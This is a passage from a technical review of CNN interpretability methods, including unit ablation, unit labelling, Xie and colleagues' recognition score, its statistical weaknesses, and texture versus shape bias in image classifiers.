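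Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. When they removed one unit that detects beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. More than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy by more than 10% for at least one category.

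The worst-affected of 365 categories will show some drop by chance, particularly with only 200 test images per category. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried removing random mixtures of units, which caused smaller drops in the worst-affected category. The affected categories also made sense, since a bed unit should matter for recognising bedrooms and hostels.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of ablations, on a VGG-16 trained on scenes. It tests how well the network tells each category from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four units most important for "ski resort", which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy on that category from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy at classifying scenes across all categories barely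 changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units kept and the other 492 removed, ski resort accuracy was 77.7%.

The same pattern held across all 365 categories. Removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing all the others lowered it by only 3.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate ones, so the result is not just due to a lucky choice of units. It is strong evidence that a small part of the last convolutional layer carries most of the information about each scene.

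The unit labels are less certain than the effect on accuracy, because Bau and colleagues replaced human outlines with those of a segmentation program, which has an average intersection over union of 23.4% on objects. Measured against the program's outlines, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object. Like the bed unit in AlexNet, one aeroplane unit detected its object much better than it outlined it. Its overlap score was 9.0%, but a threshold on its strongest activation separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy.

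Bau and colleagues also examined a photograph of a ski resort altered imperceptibly to make the network classify it as a bedroom. The change reduced the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and increased those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Deconvolution showed no sign of a similar attack on the panda photograph, so the activations of labelled units can be more useful than deconvolution for finding out why a network made a mistake.

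Ablation can mislead when several units have the same function, because the remaining units can compensate for the one removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this as a reason for the conflicting results. It also notes that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that penalised class selectivity during training and found that the networks did not need it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class-selective units matter for learning in the first epochs.

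These training experiments concern selectivity for output classes, which is different from responding to an object. A unit that detects beds helps the network recognise bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms, so it may not be very selective for any one of them. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept were those important to many scene categories.

### One unit or a combination

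If many units represent beds, the feature map of a single "bed unit" will miss part of the network's representation of them. A rotation experiment suggests, however, that individual units match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of units do. Suppose one unit responds to beds and another to lamps. Replacing them with their sum and difference loses no information, because the next layer can recover the originals, but neither new unit represents a single object. Zhou and colleagues used random rotations to mix all 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer in a similar way, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. After they retrained the upper layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated units, compared with 51.9% without rotation. Training therefore tends to align units with concepts, even though a network can classify scenes about as well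 without that alignment.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested whether single units are enough. For each concept, they learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit in a layer and predicted the concept's mask as

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

where $A_k$ is a unit's feature map, $T_k$ is its threshold, the bracket is 1 where the activation exceeds it, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Pixels above 0.5 count as the concept, which means that the weighted sum must be positive. If a bedding unit has a weight of 2 and a sofa unit a weight of −3, a duvet that activates only the first gets 2 and counts as bed. A cushion on a sofa activates both and gets −1, so the prediction leaves it out. The bedding unit alone would have marked both.

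In the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination outlined 75.7% of the concepts at least as well as the best single unit did. For detecting whether a concept was present anywhere in the image, it matched or beat the best unit on 88.1% of concepts. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects. A combination should usually do at least as well, because a single unit is the special case in which all other weights are zero, so the size of the advantage is more informative. For networks trained with labels, combinations scored two to four times as high as single units on average. About 16 units gave the best outlines for objects, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used that number for its comparisons.

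Fong and Vedaldi also found that different objects can share a unit. One unit matched the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In many photographs of dogs, the best single dog unit did not overlap the dog at all, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Pictures of a unit's strongest responses do not show these failures. Combining units with learned weights can outline an object well, but this shows only that the layer contains the information, not that the network combines it in the same way to classify a scene.

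Units labelled as object detectors also respond to images without the object. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined 15 units in GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Each was active for nearly every bus, but also for 72% to 97% of the images without one. The paper counted any activation above zero, a much looser standard than Network Dissection's top 0.5%. On average, the units responded about two to six times as strongly to buses as to other images, so their responses carry information about buses, but a weak response is poor evidence of one.

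Some units respond to several concepts that have no obvious connection to each other. Anthropic (2023) describes one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) presents a way to find such units and split them into units that respond to one concept each.

The results from the two sides are compatible, since individual units match objects far better than random mixtures do, and a well-chosen combination usually matches them better still. A single unit's map is a reasonable place to start when locating a bed, but a weak or absent response in that unit does not show that the network failed to detect it.

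### Newer ways of labelling units

Several methods allow more complex labels than Network Dissection's single word. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes labels such as "cat OR dog", weighted sums such as three parts dog to two parts cat, and separate labels for five ranges of a unit's activation, which also cover weaker responses. MAIA uses a language model that can edit or generate images to test candidate labels. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label units in both convolutional networks and transformers without further training. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives a vision-language model contrasting examples to help it describe a unit.

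Concept induction uses logical reasoning to find a label. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a ResNet50V2 that classified ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each of the 64 units in a fully connected layer near the output, the procedure was:

1. Put images that activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum in a positive set, and those at 20% or below in a negative set.
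2. Link the objects annotated in each image to a hierarchy of about two million concepts derived from Wikipedia.
3. Search for a description that fits the positive images and excludes the negative ones.
4. Search Google Images for that description, and confirm the label if at least 80% of the new images activate the unit.

The search ranks descriptions by coverage, the share of images they sort correctly. If "crosswalk" applies to 36 of 40 positive images and 6 of 60 negative ones, its coverage is (36 + 54)/100 = 0.90. In the actual network, one unit labelled "crosswalk" responded to 88.7% of new crosswalk images and 28.9% of the images found with other labels.

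Concept induction produced 19 distinct labels that passed a statistical test on further images, compared with 12 from GPT-4 and 5 from CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches units to words with an image-and-text model. However, GPT-4 gave passing labels to more units, 25 compared with 19 for concept induction. These units have no spatial positions, so the labels indicate what a unit responds to but not where it appears in the photograph.

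Confirming a unit's label also does not test how the unit responds to other images. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) found in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* that one skyscraper unit was active for 99.4% of skyscraper images but also for 54.9% of other images. When they required four skyscraper units to be active together, these rates fell to 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of other images.

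They treat figures like the 13.1% as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance also depends on how common skyscrapers are. If one photograph in ten shows a skyscraper, 59% of the detections by the group of four would be false, compared with 83% for the single unit. Combining units reduces false detections, as it did in Net2Vec, but they remain common unless the activation threshold is also raised. With the threshold at 20% of each unit's maximum, the group responded to only 0.9% of the other images.

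Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with photographs from SUN and a different network. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, 29 of which passed the statistical test. A crosswalk unit appeared again and was among the most specific, responding to 23.4% of other images. But six units were labelled "snowy mountain", which was also one of the ten scene categories, so their activity may just reflect the network's classification. Another unit was labelled "broccoli, cheese", which is unlikely to be useful for classifying rooms, streets and mountains. That unit may detect something else that often appears with food.

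In the most recent version, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced object names with measurements of edges, texture and similar properties in patches of farm images. They tested 48,013 pairings of a unit with a property, at several depths, and confirmed 27.4%. The average confirmation rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. The low rate in deep layers does not mean that those units are uninterpretable. The available descriptions did not include objects, so even a unit that detects beds would probably fail this test.

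## Scoring how well a set of feature maps covers an object

In *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017) started with objects, whereas most methods for labelling units start with a unit and look for a description that fits it. For each object that annotators had outlined in a photograph, they searched the last convolutional layer of a scene network for a group of feature maps that together cover the object. They then tested whether the network classifies a scene more accurately when its feature maps cover the objects well.

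Xie and colleagues used groups of feature maps because single maps had proved inconsistent. In an AlexNet trained on objects, deconvolving one feature map seemed to show a cat's face or fur for one photograph, but nothing recognisable of the cat for another. Net2Vec also combines units, but it learns one set of weights for each concept, whereas Xie and colleagues used no weights and chose a new group for every object in every photograph.

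### Adding feature maps one at a time

Let $M$ be the object's mask and $G$ a group of feature maps. Deconvolution projects each map in $G$ back to pixels, and $D(G)$ is the set of pixels where the sum of these projections shows activation. The recognition score is the intersection over union of $D(G)$ and the mask, $S(G)=\mathrm{IoU}(M,D(G))$.

A layer with 256 feature maps has about $10^{77}$ possible groups, far too many to try. Xie and colleagues therefore used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step and never reverses it:

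1. Start with an empty group and a score of zero.
2. Try adding each remaining feature map to the group, and calculate the score each time.
3. Find the map that gives the highest score.
4. If this map raises the score by more than 0.01, keep it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

For example, suppose an object has 20 pixels, and maps A, B and C are the best candidates in the first three rounds:

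| Group | Object pixels covered | Pixels covered outside the object | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 12/24 = 0.50 |
| A and B | 18 | 10 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 20 | 22 | 20/42 = 0.48 |

The algorithm keeps A and B and rejects C. Adding C would cover the rest of the object, but also 12 more pixels outside it.

Suppose a new map adds $p$ pixels inside the object and $q$ outside. The union already contains the whole object, so it grows only by $q$, and the score rises if $p/q$ is greater than the current score. Map B adds 6 pixels inside and 6 outside, a ratio of 1, which is above the current score of 0.50. Map C adds 2 inside and 12 outside, a ratio of 0.17, which is below the current score of 0.60. The required ratio increases as the score rises, and a map that repeats what the group already covers adds nothing to the score. This suits Xie and colleagues' aim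 of finding small groups whose maps respond to different parts of the object.

The example assumes that a group covers every pixel that at least one of its maps covers, but in a real sum of deconvolutions, positive and negative values can cancel. The definition also sets no brightness threshold for coverage. The choice of threshold could matter a lot, because Mahendran and Vedaldi found that projections continue faintly well beyond their visible part. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds would show how much the scores depend on this choice.

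A greedy search can also miss the best group. Suppose map X covers 14 of the object's 20 pixels, 7 in each half, and 4 pixels outside the object. Map Y covers exactly the left half of the object and map Z exactly the right half. X has the highest score on its own, at 14/24 = 0.58, so the algorithm takes it first. It then adds Y and Z and finishes at 20/24 = 0.83. Y and Z without X would have scored 1, but the algorithm cannot remove X.

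*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) measured how often this kind of error occurs in a related search, which combines concepts into a formula such as "cat OR car" to describe one unit. The usual method keeps several of the best candidates at each step, but when the concepts overlapped in the images, 10% to 40% of its formulas were worse than the best possible one. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues keeps only one candidate, so it probably misses the best group fairly often too. Missing it can only make a recognition score too low.

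### Scores for 370 kinds of object

The network was an AlexNet trained on the 365 scene categories of Places. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the 16 scene classes for which ADE20K has at least 99 photographs. They trained on 60% of these photographs and tested on the rest, and the network classified 74.9% of the test photographs correctly. Class sizes ranged from 99 game rooms to 2,038 streets, and always answering "street" would have been right about 27% of the time.

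They sampled 50 photographs from each class, 800 in total, which contained 370 kinds of object. They ran the greedy algorithm on the 256 feature maps of the last convolutional layer for each object in each photograph. The mean recognition score was 0.315 and the median was 0.284. The middle half of the scores lay between 0.174 and 0.429. If a group of feature maps covers an entire object and gets the median score, it also covers an area outside the object about two and a half times the object's size.

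In one bedroom photograph, the bed scored 0.802, and the summed deconvolutions showed its texture and the shape of its frame, with little outside it. The chair scored 0.287, close to the median. Its maps covered most of the chair, including the legs and back, but also lines and textures on the wall and floor. The stairs scored 0.225 because the maps missed part of the stairs and covered parts of the wall and door.

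These scores are much higher than those for single units, but the two are not comparable. Network Dissection accepts a label for a unit at 0.04, and Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found an average overlap of 0.059 between the units of a scene-trained ResNet-18 and their best single concepts. Those scores cover the whole collection, including photographs without the object. The recognition score is calculated on one photograph at a time, always one that contains the object, using whichever maps fit best there.

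### Recognition scores and scene accuracy

For each of the 16 scenes, Xie and colleagues compared the average recognition score of its objects with the network's accuracy on that scene. The correlation was only 0.187, so the average score accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy.

Skyscrapers and snowy mountains had the best results on both measures. Mountains scored 0.562 in the snowy mountain photographs. In the skyscraper photographs, the sky scored 0.532, the skyscrapers 0.407 and other buildings 0.362. Airport terminals were difficult for the network even though their objects scored well. Floors scored 0.585 and ceilings 0.559, and both appeared in at least 45 of the 50 photographs. Shops and armchairs also scored about 0.55, but they appeared in only one of the sampled photographs.

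Xie and colleagues drew two hypotheses from such cases. One is that objects which rarely appear in a scene give the network too few examples to link them to it. They define the popularity of an object $c$ in a scene $s$ as

$$P(c,s)=\frac{\text{sampled photographs of } s \text{ that contain } c}{\text{sampled photographs of } s}$$

In every scene, most kinds of object had a popularity below 0.2. For each scene, they plotted the number of photographs containing each kind of object against that object's average recognition score and fitted a straight line. A steep line means objects with high scores tend to appear in more photographs. The slope had a correlation of 0.444 with accuracy, which they interpret as support for the hypothesis.

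The slopes might also differ because some scenes contain more rare objects than others. If an object appears in only one photograph, its average score is a single measurement and therefore noisy. This noise spreads the points sideways and flattens the fitted line, so scenes with many rare objects could have flatter lines even if the network doesn't treat those objects differently. Leaving out objects that appear in fewer than, say, five photographs would reduce this effect.

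Their other hypothesis is that objects help more if they appear in few kinds of scene. The uniqueness score measures this:

$$U(c)=1-\frac{\text{scene classes in which } c \text{ appears}}{\text{all scene classes}}$$

Walls appeared in 15 of the 16 classes and had the lowest uniqueness, 1 − 15/16 = 0.063. Floors appeared in 12 and had a uniqueness of 0.25. Of the 370 kinds of object, 210 appeared in only one class, so each had a uniqueness of 0.9375.

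Xie and colleagues called an object "unique" if its uniqueness was above a threshold $\alpha$ and "misleading" otherwise. They left out objects whose popularity was not above a second threshold, $\beta$. They reported their main results for $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.4$. At these values, even "unique" objects can appear in up to seven of the 16 scenes, while "misleading" objects appear in eight or more. Both kinds must appear in more than 20 of a scene's 50 photographs.

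The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy across the 16 scenes. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if there were no real relationship. Xie and colleagues report the last two p-values, and the first two follow from the standard formula for 16 data points.

| Measure for each scene | Correlation with accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
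| Average score of all objects | 0.187 | 0.49 |
| Slope of popularity against score | 0.444 | 0.085 |
| Average score of objects found in few scenes | 0.454 | 0.078 |
| Average score of objects common to many scenes | −0.528 | 0.036 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that recognising distinctive objects helps the network decide correctly, while recognising common ones may mislead it. This is a reasonable explanation of the airport terminal results, because a floor and a ceiling could belong to almost any indoor scene. But the recognition score depends on more than what the network recognises.

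### The advantage of large objects

A map that covers the entire image gets a score equal to the object's share of the image. That score is 0.30 for a ceiling that fills 30% of the image, which is above the study's median, and 0.02 for a lamp that fills 2%. The greedy algorithm can choose any of the 256 maps, so a large surface starts with a high score if even one map covers most of the image.

This effect doesn't explain all the scores. The average object in a scene photograph is small, so the effect alone would give it a score far below 0.284. The effect is more serious for floors, walls and skies, which matter most for the negative correlation. Photographs dominated by bare walls and floors may also be hard to classify. These surfaces would then have high recognition scores in scenes with low accuracy, even if the network's response to them had nothing to do with its errors.

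One correction is to rescale the score by the object's share of the image, $a$:

$$S'=\frac{S-a}{1-a}$$

After the correction, a map that covers everything scores 0, and a perfect one still scores 1. For example, a floor that fills 40% of a photograph and scores 0.585 would drop to 0.31, while a chair that fills 2% and scores 0.287 would drop to 0.27, so most of the difference would disappear. A further control would correlate each scene's accuracy with the area of its common surfaces, without using the network's feature maps. If area alone gave a correlation near −0.5, the deconvolutions would add little.

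Intersection over union itself is a sound choice of measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a unit's label, checking whether the score falls when half of the correct concept labels are missing and when there are extra ones. Only five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union. In the paper's example, a unit responds to the three pets among six animals. Intersection over union gives 1 for the label "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", whereas a measure that considers only the images activating the unit gives 1 for both. However, these tests assume that the activations are fixed before the comparison with the labels, whereas in the recognition score the object's mask also determines which feature maps to include.

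### Choosing the maps with the mask in hand

Using the same data to select something and then to evaluate it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warn in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that selecting among noisy measurements this way can invalidate an otherwise appropriate analysis. The greedy algorithm compares 256 feature maps with the mask, keeps those that fit and then scores their fit to the same mask.

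Selection alone can produce high scores. Suppose a photograph is divided into 16 cells, the object fills four of them, and each of 256 maps covers four cells at random. The average map scores 0.16. A given map has a 48 in 1,820 (2.6%) chance of covering exactly three of the object's cells, so at least one of the 256 will almost certainly cover three or more and score at least 3/5 = 0.60. Another of the maps will nearly always cover the missing cell while adding no more than one cell outside the object, which raises the score to at least 4/6 = 0.67. The maps contain no information about the object, but the selected pair scores well above the study's upper quartile of 0.429.

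Unlike random cells, real feature maps are smooth, and many respond to the same edges, so 256 of them offer far fewer independent chances of a good fit. The example shows the direction of the bias, but its size in AlexNet has to be measured.

Choosing a new group of feature maps for every photograph also makes the scores harder to interpret. A score of 0.802 means that some group covered this particular bed. In the next bedroom, the algorithm may choose entirely different maps, perhaps ones it used for a sofa in another photograph. Counting how often it chooses the same maps for different beds would show whether the network has a stable group for beds.

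A better procedure is to choose one group for each kind of object on half of the photographs and calculate its score on the other half. Fong and Vedaldi split their data similarly for Net2Vec, choosing the best single unit and learning the weights for combinations on training images, then measuring the overlap on validation images. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the same separation for unit labels in general. This would exclude kinds of object that appear in only one photograph, but a score from one photograph is only weak evidence of how the network represents that kind of object.

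Later work by Hitzler, a co-author of the 2017 paper, also uses separate images. Dalal and colleagues estimated the error margins of their unit labels, then checked them on ADE20K photographs whose annotations online workers had improved. *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, attaches such a margin to each label. These methods test what units respond to but do not correct the recognition score.

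A useful control for the original score would be to run the greedy algorithm on borrowed masks, such as the outline of a bed from one photograph placed over another photograph with no bed in that position. The borrowed mask would have the same size and shape as the real one, and the algorithm would have the same 256 maps to choose from. If borrowed bed masks scored 0.5 on average, a score of 0.8 for real beds would be much less impressive than it looks. The control would be slightly too easy to beat because real masks follow edges in the photograph, unlike borrowed ones. Any method that redraws edges would therefore score higher on real masks, even in a network that has learned nothing.

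### An untrained network for comparison

Xie and colleagues did not calculate recognition scores for a network with random weights. This comparison matters because untrained networks can locate objects surprisingly well. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) added up all the feature maps at the end of a network, kept the positions where the sum was above average and drew a box around them. They counted the box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5.

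| Source of the box | ImageNet, boxes correct (%) | Bird photographs, boxes correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| AlexNet, random weights | 34.6 | 24.8 |
| Whole image as the box | 38.8 | 19.1 |

Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds usually have less texture than objects, so a ReLU is more likely to set background activations to zero. In support of this, replacing the ReLUs in the random ResNet-50 with sigmoids, which have no cut-off at zero, lowered its result on birds from 41.8% to 22.6%.

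The results are more reassuring for AlexNet, the network in the 2017 study. With random weights, it did worse than the whole-image box on ImageNet and only slightly better on birds. But Cao and Wu added up all the feature maps, while the greedy algorithm can pick the best ones. Deconvolution can also redraw much of a photograph in a random network with max pooling, and the resulting pictures depend little on the chosen unit. The score of an untrained AlexNet is therefore hard to predict.

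In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used untrained networks as a control in a similar setting. They divided the activations of units in a ResNet-18 into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, they searched for the formula of up to three concepts that best matched where those activations occurred in ADE20K photographs. The average overlap was highest for the weakest activations (0.27) and lowest for the strongest (0.09).

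The formulas for the weakest activations were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours combined with something general like the sky. In untrained networks, the search gave this kind of formula for all five ranges. The highest overlaps in the trained network therefore came from activations that seemed to represent nothing specific. La Rosa and colleagues also point out that longer formulas can raise the overlap artificially. The greedy algorithm can do the same by adding feature maps to a group, although the minimum gain of 0.01 limits this.

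The same control would be simple to run for the recognition score. Researchers could repeat the search on the same photographs and masks, using AlexNet with several sets of random weights. The difference between the trained and untrained scores for each object would measure how much training contributes. A further comparison with an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet would show how much of that contribution is specific to training on scenes.

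### Sixteen scenes and a grid of thresholds

The link between recognition score and accuracy would be uncertain even if the score were perfect, because the analysis has only 16 data points. The 800 photographs are grouped by scene, and each scene contributes one accuracy and one average score. With 16 points, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.50 to reach the usual 5% significance level. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated unrelated quantities with 15 samples and found that the false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. The correlation of −0.528 has a magnitude in that range. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.04, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent.

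The thresholds make the evidence weaker still. Xie and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives about 400 usable pairs. For each pair, they combined the average score of the "unique" objects with that of the "misleading" ones:

$$S_{\text{syn}}=\frac{S_{\text{unique}}+1-S_{\text{mislead}}}{2}$$

They then chose the pair for which this combined score had the highest correlation with accuracy, 0.521. The p-values for that pair, 0.078 and 0.036, are not corrected for this search. A proper correction could easily raise 0.036 above 0.05.

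The correction should be much smaller than for 400 separate experiments, because neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same objects. For example, uniqueness changes in steps of 1/16, so $\alpha = 0.50$ and $\alpha = 0.55$ give identical groups. The correlation for common objects was also negative over much of the grid, mainly where $\alpha$ was below 0.7, which supports the result. However, every pair uses the same 16 accuracies, so a chance pattern in one part of the grid would tend to appear in neighbouring parts.

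A permutation test would account for the threshold search without new photographs. Researchers would shuffle the 16 accuracies among the scenes, repeat the whole search and record the highest correlation. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value for the combined score would be the share of shuffles whose highest correlation was at least 0.521.

Differences between groups of scenes could also produce a correlation. Eleven of the 16 scenes are indoors, and the other five, including the two with the best results, are outdoors. Makin and Orban de Xivry show that pooling two groups can create a strong correlation even if there is none within either group. This would happen here if outdoor scenes were easier to classify and had lower scores for common surfaces. Testing the indoor scenes separately would remove the problem, but with 11 scenes a correlation would have to reach about 0.60 to be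 significant.

The number of training photographs differed about twentyfold between scenes, which may also have affected accuracy. Training on the same number for each scene would remove this influence. The test sets for game rooms, airport terminals, corridors and offices each contained fewer than 50 photographs, so the 50 sampled from each of these classes must have included some that the network had trained on.

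More scenes would help with most of these problems. A study needs about 85 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Places has enough categories but no object outlines, so researchers would need a segmentation program like the one Bau and colleagues used, and its errors would affect the scores.

Mu and Andreas tested a similar link with more data points. For each of 512 units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places, they measured the unit's overlap with its best formula of up to ten concepts and the network's accuracy on images that strongly activated the unit. The correlation was 0.31, which would be very unlikely by chance if the units were independent. The units share images, so they are not fully independent, and the analysis compares units, whereas Xie and colleagues compare scenes. Still, it is better evidence for a modest link between overlap and accuracy in scene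 networks.

That link does not hold for every task. Mu and Andreas found a correlation of −0.60 in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Many of the units that were easiest to describe responded to superficial clues, such as the word "nobody", which often appeared in contradictory sentences. Units that match concepts closely can therefore still accompany poor decisions if the concepts are unreliable clues. Xie and colleagues give much the same explanation for floors and ceilings.

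### Testing whether common objects mislead the network

A correlation across scenes cannot show that how well feature maps cover an object affects the network's answer. In the introduction to the submitted draft of *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Xie and colleagues acknowledged that units recognising an object may have little effect if later layers give them little weight. For future work, they proposed covering up rare objects in the photographs and developing a measure of how much recognising an object matters to the decision.

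Ablation would more directly test the hypothesis that common objects such as floors and ceilings mislead the network. Researchers could select the feature maps for floors and ceilings on one set of photographs, then set those maps to zero and run the network on new photographs of airport terminals. For comparison, they would zero the same number of other maps with similar average activations. If floors and ceilings mislead the network, accuracy should rise when their maps are off. If accuracy falls, the network was using those surfaces to recognise terminals, perhaps because terminals have distinctive floors and ceilings.

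## Reliance on texture and shape

For the bed that scored 0.802, Xie and colleagues described the summed deconvolution as capturing the bed's texture and the shape of its frame. Their description of how the picture looks doesn't establish whether the network detected the bed by its texture, its shape or both. A network that relies on texture might respond just as strongly to a duvet on a washing line, while one that relies on shape should also respond to a bare metal frame.

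### Why coverage cannot separate texture from shape

The recognition score depends only on which pixels the deconvolutions cover, and an object's texture and shape occupy the same pixels. Suppose one group of feature maps responds to quilted fabric and another to the arrangement of headboard, mattress and legs. If the deconvolutions of each group cover the same 80% of the bed and nothing outside it, both groups score 0.80.

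A response confined to the outline would score badly. If a bed is 120 pixels wide and 100 high, a five-pixel band just inside its outline contains 12,000 − 110 × 90 = 2,100 pixels, so a group that covered only this band would score 0.175, while one that covered the fabric but missed the band would score 0.825. However, a high score is not evidence that the group relies on texture, because deconvolution redraws much of the photograph around an activation, including any fabric inside the outline.

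A deconvolution image alone doesn't show whether a network relies on texture or shape, because the method reproduces edges whichever unit it starts from and adds artefacts that resemble texture. Researchers have used the method to support both explanations. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map that seemed to respond to grass, which is a texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, cite the object parts in deconvolution images as support for the "shape hypothesis", the view that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Their alternative is the "texture hypothesis", that textures matter more than overall shape. To compare the two, they changed the input images and recorded how the networks classified them.

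### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a picture filled with bottles is a texture, even though a single bottle is an object. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside its silhouette.

In their simpler experiments, the networks recognised grey photographs as well as colour ones, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. This fits the texture hypothesis. However, networks often fail on any image that looks unlike their training photographs, whatever information it lacks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images in which both kinds of information, or cues, are present but point to different categories. The cue-conflict test works as follows:

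1. Collect 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. Collect 48 texture images, three per category. Keep only images that all four test networks classify correctly.
2. Combine an object with a texture by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the fine patterns of another. Make five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total.
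3. Have people and networks assign each image to one of the 16 categories.
4. Leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category. In the rest, count the answers that match the shape, $n_s$, and those that match the texture, $n_t$.

The shape bias is then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

For example, if a network's label matches the shape in 30 images, the texture in 90 and neither in 80, its shape bias is 30/120, or 25%, because the other 80 images are excluded.

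Ten people took the main version of the test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

| | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

The best-known example combines a cat's shape with elephant skin. ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat. AlexNet was the most evenly balanced of the four networks between texture and shape. Xie and colleagues also used the AlexNet architecture for the bed, but trained it on scenes.

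Changing the training images can change a network's preference for texture, so the architecture alone does not determine it. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to tell the classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It also performed well on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 92.9% for a normally trained network. The normally trained network had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on the repainted images, which may again be partly because they looked unfamiliar.

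Geirhos and colleagues found that a network could learn more about shape without losing accuracy. After they trained it on both sets and then fine-tuned it on the ordinary photographs, its top-1 accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.7%. Using this network as the basis of a system that draws boxes around objects also raised the standard detection score from 70.7 to 75.1.

### What small patches can achieve

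The texture hypothesis gained some support from a network that could not use the overall shape of objects. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50 to classify an image from small patches, regardless of their arrangement. Their BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the area of a standard 224-pixel image. With 17-pixel patches, it matched AlexNet.

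Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check that their repainting had removed useful local information. A BagNet with patches nine pixels wide reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the repainted images.

BagNets do well on ImageNet using only local information, but an ordinary ResNet-50 has much wider receptive fields and may not rely on local information alone. Local information also isn't always texture, since a 33-pixel patch can contain small shapes such as an eye, a beak or the foot of a lamp.

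Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that training choices, such as blurring some of the training images, affected a network's preference for texture more than the architecture did. They also found that a network's layers can contain information about shape even when the network classifies images by texture.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

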